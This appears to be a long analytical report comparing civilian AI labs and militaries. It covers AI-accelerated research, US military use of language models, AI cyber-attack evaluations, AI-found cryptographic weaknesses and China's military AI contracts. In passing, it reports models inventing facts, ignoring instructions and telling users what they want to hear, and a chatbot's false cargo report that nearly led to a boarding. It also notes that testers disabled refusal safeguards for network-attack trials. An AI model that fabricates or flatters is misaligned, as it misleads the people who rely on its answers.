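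In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that these gaps make the famous charts misleading. He compared extrapolations of METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal research tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The title goes too far, because both measurements can be right if a model is excellent at well-defined tasks and poor at messy ones. But Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean a model can do 27 hours of ordinary office work, let alone of staff work in a headquarters.

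Choosing a research direction, like choosing a military strategy, is hard to learn because success is difficult to define and it may take years to find out who was right. The labs' loop therefore has a problem similar to the one Goldfarb and Lindsay found in war. Its advantage is that it does improve AI at tasks such as programming and mathematics, which people use to build almost all other technology, including drone software.

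### METR's study of Anthropic

METR also measured from the inside whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's work. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed training compute, staffing, surveys and internal results for released and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

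METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. These scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods.

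When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's two possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than other companies do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding the most recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An army that can see only released models would therefore underestimate how fast the lab was progressing.

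METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Based on the published figures alone, some acceleration is likely and a doubling is plausible.

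Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of each researcher. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains why in a personal essay, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes partly from more compute and partly from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model in which the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that labour would have to increase about tenfold today. Anthropic employees gave estimates as high as 12 in informal polls, though METR put little weight on them because people had answered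 without much thought.

More direct measurements give lower figures, but they measure different things. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and the METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial in which people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The group with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, so it was 1.8 times as fast. The trial covered a single task. Both groups had AI, so the gain over working without it could be much larger.

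The labs may not be able to keep this up. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, accepts that more labour has roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of compute for experiments. But he argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that such a shortage could still come later, and that some new methods may only become possible with larger training runs. If compute becomes the limit, the labs' huge supply of chips will matter even more, and an army with excellent data but few chips will find it harder to follow.

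Combat data can give an army the best AI for certain tasks in war, but there is little sign that it leads to more general AI. The labs' feedback loop works for a much wider range of tasks, although it is still weak where nobody can quickly check the answer. The table compares the two, and its combat column draws mainly on Ukraine.

| | Learning from combat | Learning in civilian labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
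| Cycle time | About a week to record a new weapon's sound; weeks or months for many drone updates | Seconds to hours for an automatically checked attempt; usually months for a major new model |
| Volume | Millions of hours of video and 819,737 confirmed strikes in 2025, but many failures go unrecorded | As many attempts as compute allows, such as AlphaProof's 100 million proofs, plus feedback from users |
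| Clarity of the success signal | Clear for a hit on a marked target; poor for whether the strike helped win the war | Clear for code and mathematics; poor for research direction and other matters of judgement |
| Cost of failure | A lost drone, a missed target or a soldier's life | Mostly wasted compute during training; higher once people rely on the model |
| Range of tasks improved | Recognising, tracking and intercepting particular targets, with some possible benefit for robots | Programming, mathematics and much other computer work, including the building of better AI |

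## How well civilian models serve military work

Civilian labs' fast progress helps armed forces only if general models do military work well after modest adaptation. US forces now use these models in the Maven Smart System, in an unclassified portal called GenAI.mil, and on secret networks where analysts ask them questions about intelligence.

### Inside the Maven Smart System

Every US combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations in one region or field, now has Maven, according to a Carnegie Endowment podcast. The software's biggest trial was the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

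Maven matched targets with units that could strike them and generated possible plans of attack, including the direction of approach and the munitions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described this at a Palantir event in March, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

The language model does a smaller part of the work. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that it scans and summarises relevant documents for the rest of the platform. Law firms use the same model for similar work, but an omission in military use can do more harm, for example if a summary leaves out that a barracks is now a clinic.

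People still decide what to strike. For fixed sites chosen in advance, analysts build a target list over many years, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers check each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti wrote in March that language models were far from able to make targeting decisions, and that neither the military nor Palantir had shown any wish to remove people from the process. Palantir expects the models to do more of the planning in future, and perhaps suggest strategies.

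After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it had to replace Claude in Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that Palantir's work had moved to other models months earlier, as had about 90 percent of all classified work. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, Vincent reports. Michael was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time and gave no test results, so his ranking deserves little weight. The speed of the switch better supports the commercial-lead view, because it suggests the military can change suppliers within months while keeping Maven running.

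### Office work on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 for its 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. At first the portal offered only Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. All three may handle sensitive but unclassified information.

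Staff use the portal for planning, policy and logistics documents, and for repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms. The Pentagon also suggests using Grok for market research before a purchase. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*) that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, and that much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, supply and contracting. Large companies have the same paperwork, so a model that handles it well for them should need little military-specific training. Staff remain responsible for checking drafts and deciding whether to send them.

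GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by the end of August, more than half of the workforce. That total includes people who tried it only once as well as daily users, and many of them were under orders. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told everyone in the department to make AI part of their work immediately. One official told Vincent that members of the official's team must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Widespread use therefore shows that the models are available, but is much weaker evidence that they help.

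### Questions about secret intelligence

On classified networks, analysts can give a model intelligence reports and ask what they mean. They used models this way to analyse targets during the war with Iran, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Jananne Swoopes, the Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence, said at a conference that AI already gets data to analysts faster and helps them study target systems, such as an enemy's air defences. She wants it to eventually help at every stage, from collecting intelligence to judging whether a strike worked.

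Intelligence analysis is harder for a model than office work because the model has to combine fragments of information from sources of varying quality, and an analyst may have no quick way to check the result. The analyst still decides whether to believe the answer, and a commander decides how to act on it.

Some commands don't yet have a complete record of the AI models their staff use. Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, chief information officer of US Strategic Command, said the command was working on a registry of its models and a way to track who has access to them, according to GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*. Without these records, a command that finds a fault in a model can't easily identify the people who relied on it.

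### The case for models made for war

The founders of military AI start-ups argue that armed forces need models of their own, partly because troops who lose the link to a data centre can't carry a frontier model with them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory just to load. A portable computer with 16 gigabytes could hold at most 16 billion weights, less than 2 percent as many.

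The data centre is also a target. Defense One reports that Iran targeted an Amazon facility in Bahrain, so even a headquarters with a good connection could lose its model. In November the Army invited developers to build commercial data centres, with their own power plants, at nine US bases, according to *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). Those sites would be harder for an enemy to reach, but they wouldn't help a unit whose radio link has been jammed.

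OpenAI presents the same limit as a safeguard. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security work, said the company's contract for classified networks allows its models to run only in the cloud. Autonomous weapons have to run their software on board, so OpenAI's models can't go directly into them. The protection is partial, because a model in a data centre can still help staff decide what a weapon should hit, or relay a commander's orders to drones, as in Applied Intuition's contest entry.

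Another argument against relying on general models is that they know too little about combat. Andrew Markoff, co-founder of Smack Technologies, doubts that Claude can do the timing calculations behind a large raid. His company is developing two sets of products. One resembles the well-known chat models but is also trained on military intelligence and operators' experience, and the other is for remote battlefields. Defense One reports no test of either against a general model, so Markoff's claim that training on military data makes a large difference is still a prediction.

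The US Army has begun a similar effort, Project Aria, to develop and deploy AI models and tools for what it called "real operational problems". It announced the project just as the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic, and there seem to be no public results yet. The project shows that the Army sees a gap between what the labs sell and what soldiers need, though the Army could fill much of that gap by adapting a model it has bought.

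Critics also complain that general models confidently give wrong answers. Before allowing wide use of Anthropic's models, Pentagon officials worried that the models would invent facts and ignore instructions. Anthropic itself thought it unsafe for the military to rely on them in combat. Pete Walker, a retired Navy commander at the defence firm IntelliGenesis, says large models tend to tell users what they want to hear. His company is developing a method to make a model challenge the user's assumptions, for example by asking what would follow if the supposed cause of an event were false.

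Overconfidence calls for caution, but it is a poor reason to build a separate military model. Defense One points out that a language model from a veteran's start-up can be overconfident too. If Walker's method works, it should be as useful to a doctor or an investor as to an intelligence officer, and the civilian labs could adopt it.

### Why general models are hard to beat

The investor Sherman Williams acknowledges that most specialised firms adapt open models instead of training large ones from scratch. The general ability of their systems therefore still comes from the original models' developers.

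The general model that a military version is built on also goes out of date. If a contractor takes six months to adapt it, new general models would by then have a time horizon about three times as long, assuming the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR found. The military version would need a large gain from its special training just to keep up on work that depends on general ability, though a time horizon three times as long doesn't make a model three times as good at planning a raid.

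Civilian models can be less suited to narrower military work. A general model may improve for years without learning to recognise a secret radar signal, because its training data contains no examples of it. A contractor with recordings of the signal could build a much smaller model that recognises it better.

A sensible contractor would therefore keep its data and tests separate from any one model, and adapt each better model that comes out. The armed forces could do the same. They need their own data and tests, and some small models that work without a data centre, but the start-ups haven't shown that the armed forces need their own large general model.

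### Training on classified data

In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review*, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. This would go beyond light adaptation. The companies would probably include OpenAI and xAI, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

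Models on classified networks can already read secret documents. The text goes into the model's temporary working memory with the analyst's question. The weights stay the same, and a new conversation starts without the document. Training on the documents would change the weights, so the model could use what it had learned in any later conversation.

Training a model on documents, rather than including them in a prompt, matters most when the useful knowledge is spread over more material than fits in a prompt. An analyst might give a model ten old assessments of suspected missile sites and ask how a new site compares. A model trained on thousands of such assessments might recognise a pattern that no single one describes.

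Under the plan, a copy of the company's model would be trained in data centres approved for secret work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Decoder reports that officials wanted to test the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, sees a risk that people inside the Pentagon could obtain secrets they aren't cleared to see if the whole department uses one model trained on classified documents. When a model only reads documents without being trained on them, ordinary software can check a user's clearance before supplying each one. Training mixes the content of many documents together in the model's weights, and there is no simple way to restrict access to part of it. The Pentagon could train a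 separate version for each level of clearance, but that would cost more, and the versions for lower clearances would learn from less data.

Mistakes are also harder to correct in a trained model than in a database. If analysts find that an old assessment was wrong, they can change the database entry the same day, but a model trained on that assessment may keep repeating the error until engineers retrain it.

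There seems to be no public confirmation that training on classified data has begun. If it does begin, the results may stay in the military version, because the companies would be training copies of their models. The armed forces might then get better answers without the classified data improving the labs' civilian models.

### Twenty minutes at home, four hours at work

An official with access to GenAI.mil complained to Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home, on a private subscription, produced as much work as four hours on government systems.

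One person's estimate can't establish the size of the gap, and it doesn't measure model quality alone. Claude isn't on GenAI.mil, and ChatGPT and Grok had been there for less than two weeks. The official mainly blamed the way the portal works. It has no API, which would let other programs call a model. The official also couldn't give it access to an email inbox or build agents, which carry out a job in many steps. The limit on agents may not apply everywhere, since in July the GenAI.mil task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them.

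Military intelligence officials describe a similar problem. Robert Shaffer of US Space Command says adoption is the toughest challenge, because a model needs access to the right material while staying in the right secure environment. Security restrictions help prevent leaks, since an agent that can read a general's inbox can also leak its contents. But they also mean that the military may license an excellent model and get only a fraction of the benefit.

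New models also reach the military late. When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow, but both took almost nine months, despite the Pentagon's thirty-day target for new models. A military-specific model would need the same security approvals, so building one wouldn't remove this delay.

Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 percent. These figures are for computer vision, not the labs' language models, and the software may have improved since.

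There is also no good evidence that AI has made US strikes safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early experiments with military AI in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after US forces introduced the technology, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes may have changed at the same time.

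### The false cargo report

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report wrongly warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN journalists Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, traced the error to an AI chatbot.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at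 the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode, one of whom said it "almost started a war". CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions, so the account is a well-sourced news report, not an official finding. Schuler doesn't name the chatbot, so it's unclear whether a civilian lab's model made the mistake.

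If CNN's sources are right, this is the clearest recent case of a language model's error almost causing a military confrontation. The second use of AI did as much damage as the first, because it made a guess look like a checked report. A model with more military training might have read the manifest correctly, but it could also have made its own mistakes look official. Someone prevented the confrontation by going back to the sources. CNN found that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for such checks.

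### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. An initial US military investigation found that American forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Members of Congress say that a general from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, submitted a first version of the full inquiry in April and that the command held on to it (Egypt Independent). The Pentagon had not released the findings by late November.

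News organisations have given different accounts of AI's role in the bombing. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing told Albergotti that humans were to blame. The school was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably long been on a US target list. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources mentioned the school, but analysts either missed these signs or failed to record them.

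In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unpublished inquiry into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation, but its headline goes further than the findings. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). An analyst had noted that the site was a school, but the people preparing the strike missed the note, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

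These accounts would be compatible if Maven recommended the compound because an old database still listed it as a military site, and reviewers trusted the recommendation. That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. None of the reports establishes that a language model made an error, so the strike is only weak evidence about the quality of the civilian labs' models, though it is strong evidence of bad data and poor checking.

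More automation might have helped. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. Yet spending an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would take 125 people only one eight-hour shift, and the military had prepared many of those targets long before the war. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on protecting civilians, said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't build them.

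## Cyber attack and code-breaking: what labs and secret agencies know

A civilian model needs far less adapting to break into a computer network than to be of much use to a military headquarters, which must first connect it to its own sensors, maps and target lists. Breaking into a network consists of reading code, finding mistakes in it and writing more code, which labs already train their models to do. The same skill can help a company test its own defences or an intelligence agency get into someone else's network.

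### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated computer networks for models to attack. On 1 December 2026 it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest company network without human help in every run they completed. The network had strong protection and no deliberately planted way in. Both models did original security research. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

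A real attack would be harder in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse such requests, so an ordinary customer couldn't easily repeat the attack. Defenders would make an attack harder for anyone, but the other two conditions matter less if the attacker is an intelligence agency, which has long practice in gaining initial access and might persuade a lab to supply a model without safeguards.

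AI models have improved very quickly at cyber attacks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network at the institute. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Less than eight months after Mythos Preview's success, a model beat the hardest network.

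Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, describes a separate evaluation in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It used 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, or 38 percent.

The UK institute says its result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Success on one simulated network is better evidence of the second ability than of the first.

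These results fit the commercial-lead view well. OpenAI built general-purpose models for paying customers, and those models can also do work that armed forces and spy agencies train specialists to do. But the tests compare the models only with earlier models, and no agency has published results for its own tools.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Code-breaking offers a better chance to compare labs with agencies, because the labs recently told the agencies something about it.

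Much of the internet's security rests on public-key cryptography. A website publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it. In RSA, one of the most common systems, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, and anyone who can work out the primes can work out the secret key. It is easy to find that 3,233 is 53 times 61, but nobody has published a practical way to find the primes on an ordinary computer when the product is more than 600 digits long, or proved that no such method exists. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) warned in September that AI might break public-key encryption because the encryption depends on unproven assumptions of this kind.

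Large quantum computers could also break RSA, so governments had already begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematical problems. AI has produced some attacks on the newer systems too. Anthropic reported in July that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital documents. They also improved attacks on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected any system in use. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption standards, and that independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical.

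Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for eavesdropping and code-breaking, announced that AI companies had told the government about recent discoveries that weakened some cryptography already in use. In a notice quoted at length in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency advised those who run the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum systems immediately, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Yet on the same day the NSA and two other US bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged.

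OpenAI and Anthropic tried to ease concern with a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the findings did not affect the official post-quantum standards, were unrelated to Anthropic's paper of 30 November and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

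The statement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the threat. It doesn't name the algorithms or give the cost of an attack, and the companies said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other main kind of public-key cryptography. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reports that the labs had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

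### What the NSA reportedly asked for

The joint statement also doesn't mention a pause. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. It says Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every lab complied.

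Reuters' sources said the agency was considering further restrictions. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial users would find it harder to search for weaknesses with AI, and the NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", in a statement quoted by The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). This general denial is compatible with a pause limited to cryptography. Two days earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the government was right to decide how companies carry out such work and who sees the results. His remark makes some kind of request more likely, though the details still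 depend on anonymous sources.

### Whether a pause would help

The best-known argument against slowing the research is *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), by Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. She favours careful disclosure, but thinks slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. Cryptography also gets stronger when people try to break it, because users can abandon the systems that fail.

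HAWK is a good example of that last point. Anthropic's researchers found a flaw that weakens HAWK before anyone depended on it, which is much better than finding the flaw after banks had adopted it. Matthew Green, another cryptographer, wrote in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at this work in public, because the world is now choosing new systems (quoted in Willison, 2026).

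The strongest argument for a pause is that someone could steal the results. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared China might take the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Defenders can replace RSA without knowing exactly how an attack on it works, so a short delay might do them little harm while keeping something useful from a thief.

Replacing RSA takes much longer than any lead the American labs are likely to have. Britain's timetable gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If that estimate is right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. A Chinese lab wouldn't necessarily find these particular weaknesses within 90 days,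 but a pause would have to last years to cover the whole changeover. Goldwasser therefore seems right about the research, and keeping the details of specific attacks secret for a while is consistent with her advice.

### Two things agencies knew first

The labs' discoveries would be weaker evidence of who leads if the NSA had already known about the weaknesses. Secret agencies have been ahead in cryptography before, and outsiders didn't find out for decades.

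Public-key cryptography is one case in which a secret agency was ahead of public research. James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States in 1976. In 1977, three researchers at MIT announced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997, when it released Ellis's account, *The History of Non-Secret Encryption*.

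The other case is DES, a cipher that IBM designed in the 1970s and the US government adopted as a standard. The NSA advised on the design, and academics suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in the tables the cipher uses to scramble data. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful form of attack, differential cryptanalysis, and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. IBM kept quiet at the NSA's request, because the attack could work against many other ciphers.

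Outsiders had thus looked at the tables for years and drawn the wrong conclusion. But the NSA also persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough, which left about 72 quadrillion possible keys, few enough for an organisation with enough money to try them all. Because the agency both protects American communications and reads other people's, it is hard to infer what it knows from its advice.

These leads varied in size, and a secret lead on one problem doesn't imply a lead on another. GCHQ was about four years ahead with a practical public-key method but made little use of it. The DES team was about 16 years ahead on differential cryptanalysis but did not design the tables to resist linear cryptanalysis, an attack that Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993.

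### What is harder to hide now

Ellis and Cocks needed little more than paper and time to think. An agency today could secretly own enough chips to train a frontier model, but running them takes a lot of electricity. If it used as much power per unit of computing as OpenAI's data centres did at the end of 2025, a cluster equivalent to a million H100s would draw about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The agency could hide the site's purpose, but it would struggle to hide the power lines and cooling equipment. It would also have to hire many of the few people who know how to train these models, and their colleagues would probably notice.

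The agencies' recent behaviour is further evidence against a large hidden lead. VandeHei writes that the labs' unexpectedly fast progress "spooked" the NSA. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists the discovery was "new" and "valid". The centre is part of GCHQ, which developed public-key cryptography before anyone else, but GCHQ learned of this discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and the American government had learned of it from companies.

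On 8 December the NSA said these companies were building "the most consequential technology of this era". It was trying to smooth over a public dispute with them, so the praise is weak evidence. Its reported wish to see the labs' code-breaking results first is better evidence, since an agency that could easily produce the same results would have less need to ask.

### What outsiders can't rule out

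The NSA may still have known about the weaknesses already. It would have had a reason to ask for a pause even so, because publication would lead its targets to change their systems. Whitehouse may have meant only that the discovery was new to his centre. The US government was already moving its systems to post-quantum cryptography because of quantum computers, so the NSA could have kept a second reason for the move secret, much as it did with DES. It seems more likely that at least some of what the labs found was new to the agency, but the evidence is thin.

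A secret programme also doesn't have to train a frontier model to be ahead in code-breaking. It could build a smaller model for mathematics alone, or rent chips in a commercial data centre under a classified contract, where outsiders could see the building but wouldn't know the customer. It could also take a lab's model and train it further on decades of unpublished NSA research that no lab can read. VandeHei notes that some of the agency's best tools have long been highly classified. Success wouldn't be visible either, because reading intercepted messages causes no visible damage and a country that can do it has every reason to keep it secret.

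The same uncertainty applies to agencies in China and Russia, which have disclosed even less. In the United States, the NSA's proposed first look would make future comparisons harder. If Anthropic's cryptography work stays on hold while government mathematicians study what it has already found, the agency could move ahead using a civilian lab's discovery, and the public might not learn of it until long afterwards.

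## How China, Israel and Europe divide the work

Chinese labs work under a government that has tried for decades to give its army access to civilian technology. In the United States, by contrast, the NSA reportedly had to ask labs to slow their cryptography research. Israeli military intelligence has trained its own large language model. Epoch AI estimated chip use at five leading labs, none of which has a European owner. European countries are entering the field largely through defence.

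### Military-civil fusion in China

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged the state-owned companies that supplied China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to make civilian goods as well. He wanted to help the economy and make these companies more efficient. Military-civil fusion, which President Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping later made a central policy, gives the civilian side a bigger role by opening military contracts to civilian companies and universities, so that the PLA can use their technology and its old suppliers face some competition. Officials now use the phrase less in public, but McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, see no change in the goals.

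Companies also have commercial reasons to take part. A company that does well on a public contract may be invited to bid for work the PLA never advertises, and profit margins can be higher than on civilian sales. Registered military suppliers can also get subsidies.

### Who wins the PLA's contracts

McFaul and colleagues at CSET collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA named the winner of an AI-related contract in 2023 or 2024. They included anything that supports the development or use of AI or autonomous technology, so the data cover drones and virtual-reality trainers as well as language models. They then looked up who owned the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

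| Type of supplier | Organisations | Total value | Average contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

State-owned companies won about 63 percent of this money, though more than a fifth of the contracts have no published value. But companies that report no state ownership won the most contracts as a group, 764. Eleven of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. CETC, a military electronics conglomerate, led with 90 contracts. iFlytek Digital, the most successful of the newer companies, won 20, including one for a speech translation system.

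The researchers relied on what each company said about its ownership, so some of the newer companies are less independent than the label suggests. Sichuan Tengden, for example, sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. But its founder used to be a senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments have invested heavily in it.

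The contracts with a published value total $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces. In an earlier study of PLA contracts, CSET judged the PLA's investment in AI roughly equal to the US military's, so the public notices probably cover a small part of that investment. If the large secret projects go mainly to the old state suppliers, the newer companies' share of all spending is smaller than the table suggests.

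A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from the same two years. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. One was for software that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The researchers think the PLA is experimenting widely and is looking outside the state conglomerates because those have struggled to develop this kind of technology.

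### Commercial language models on military networks

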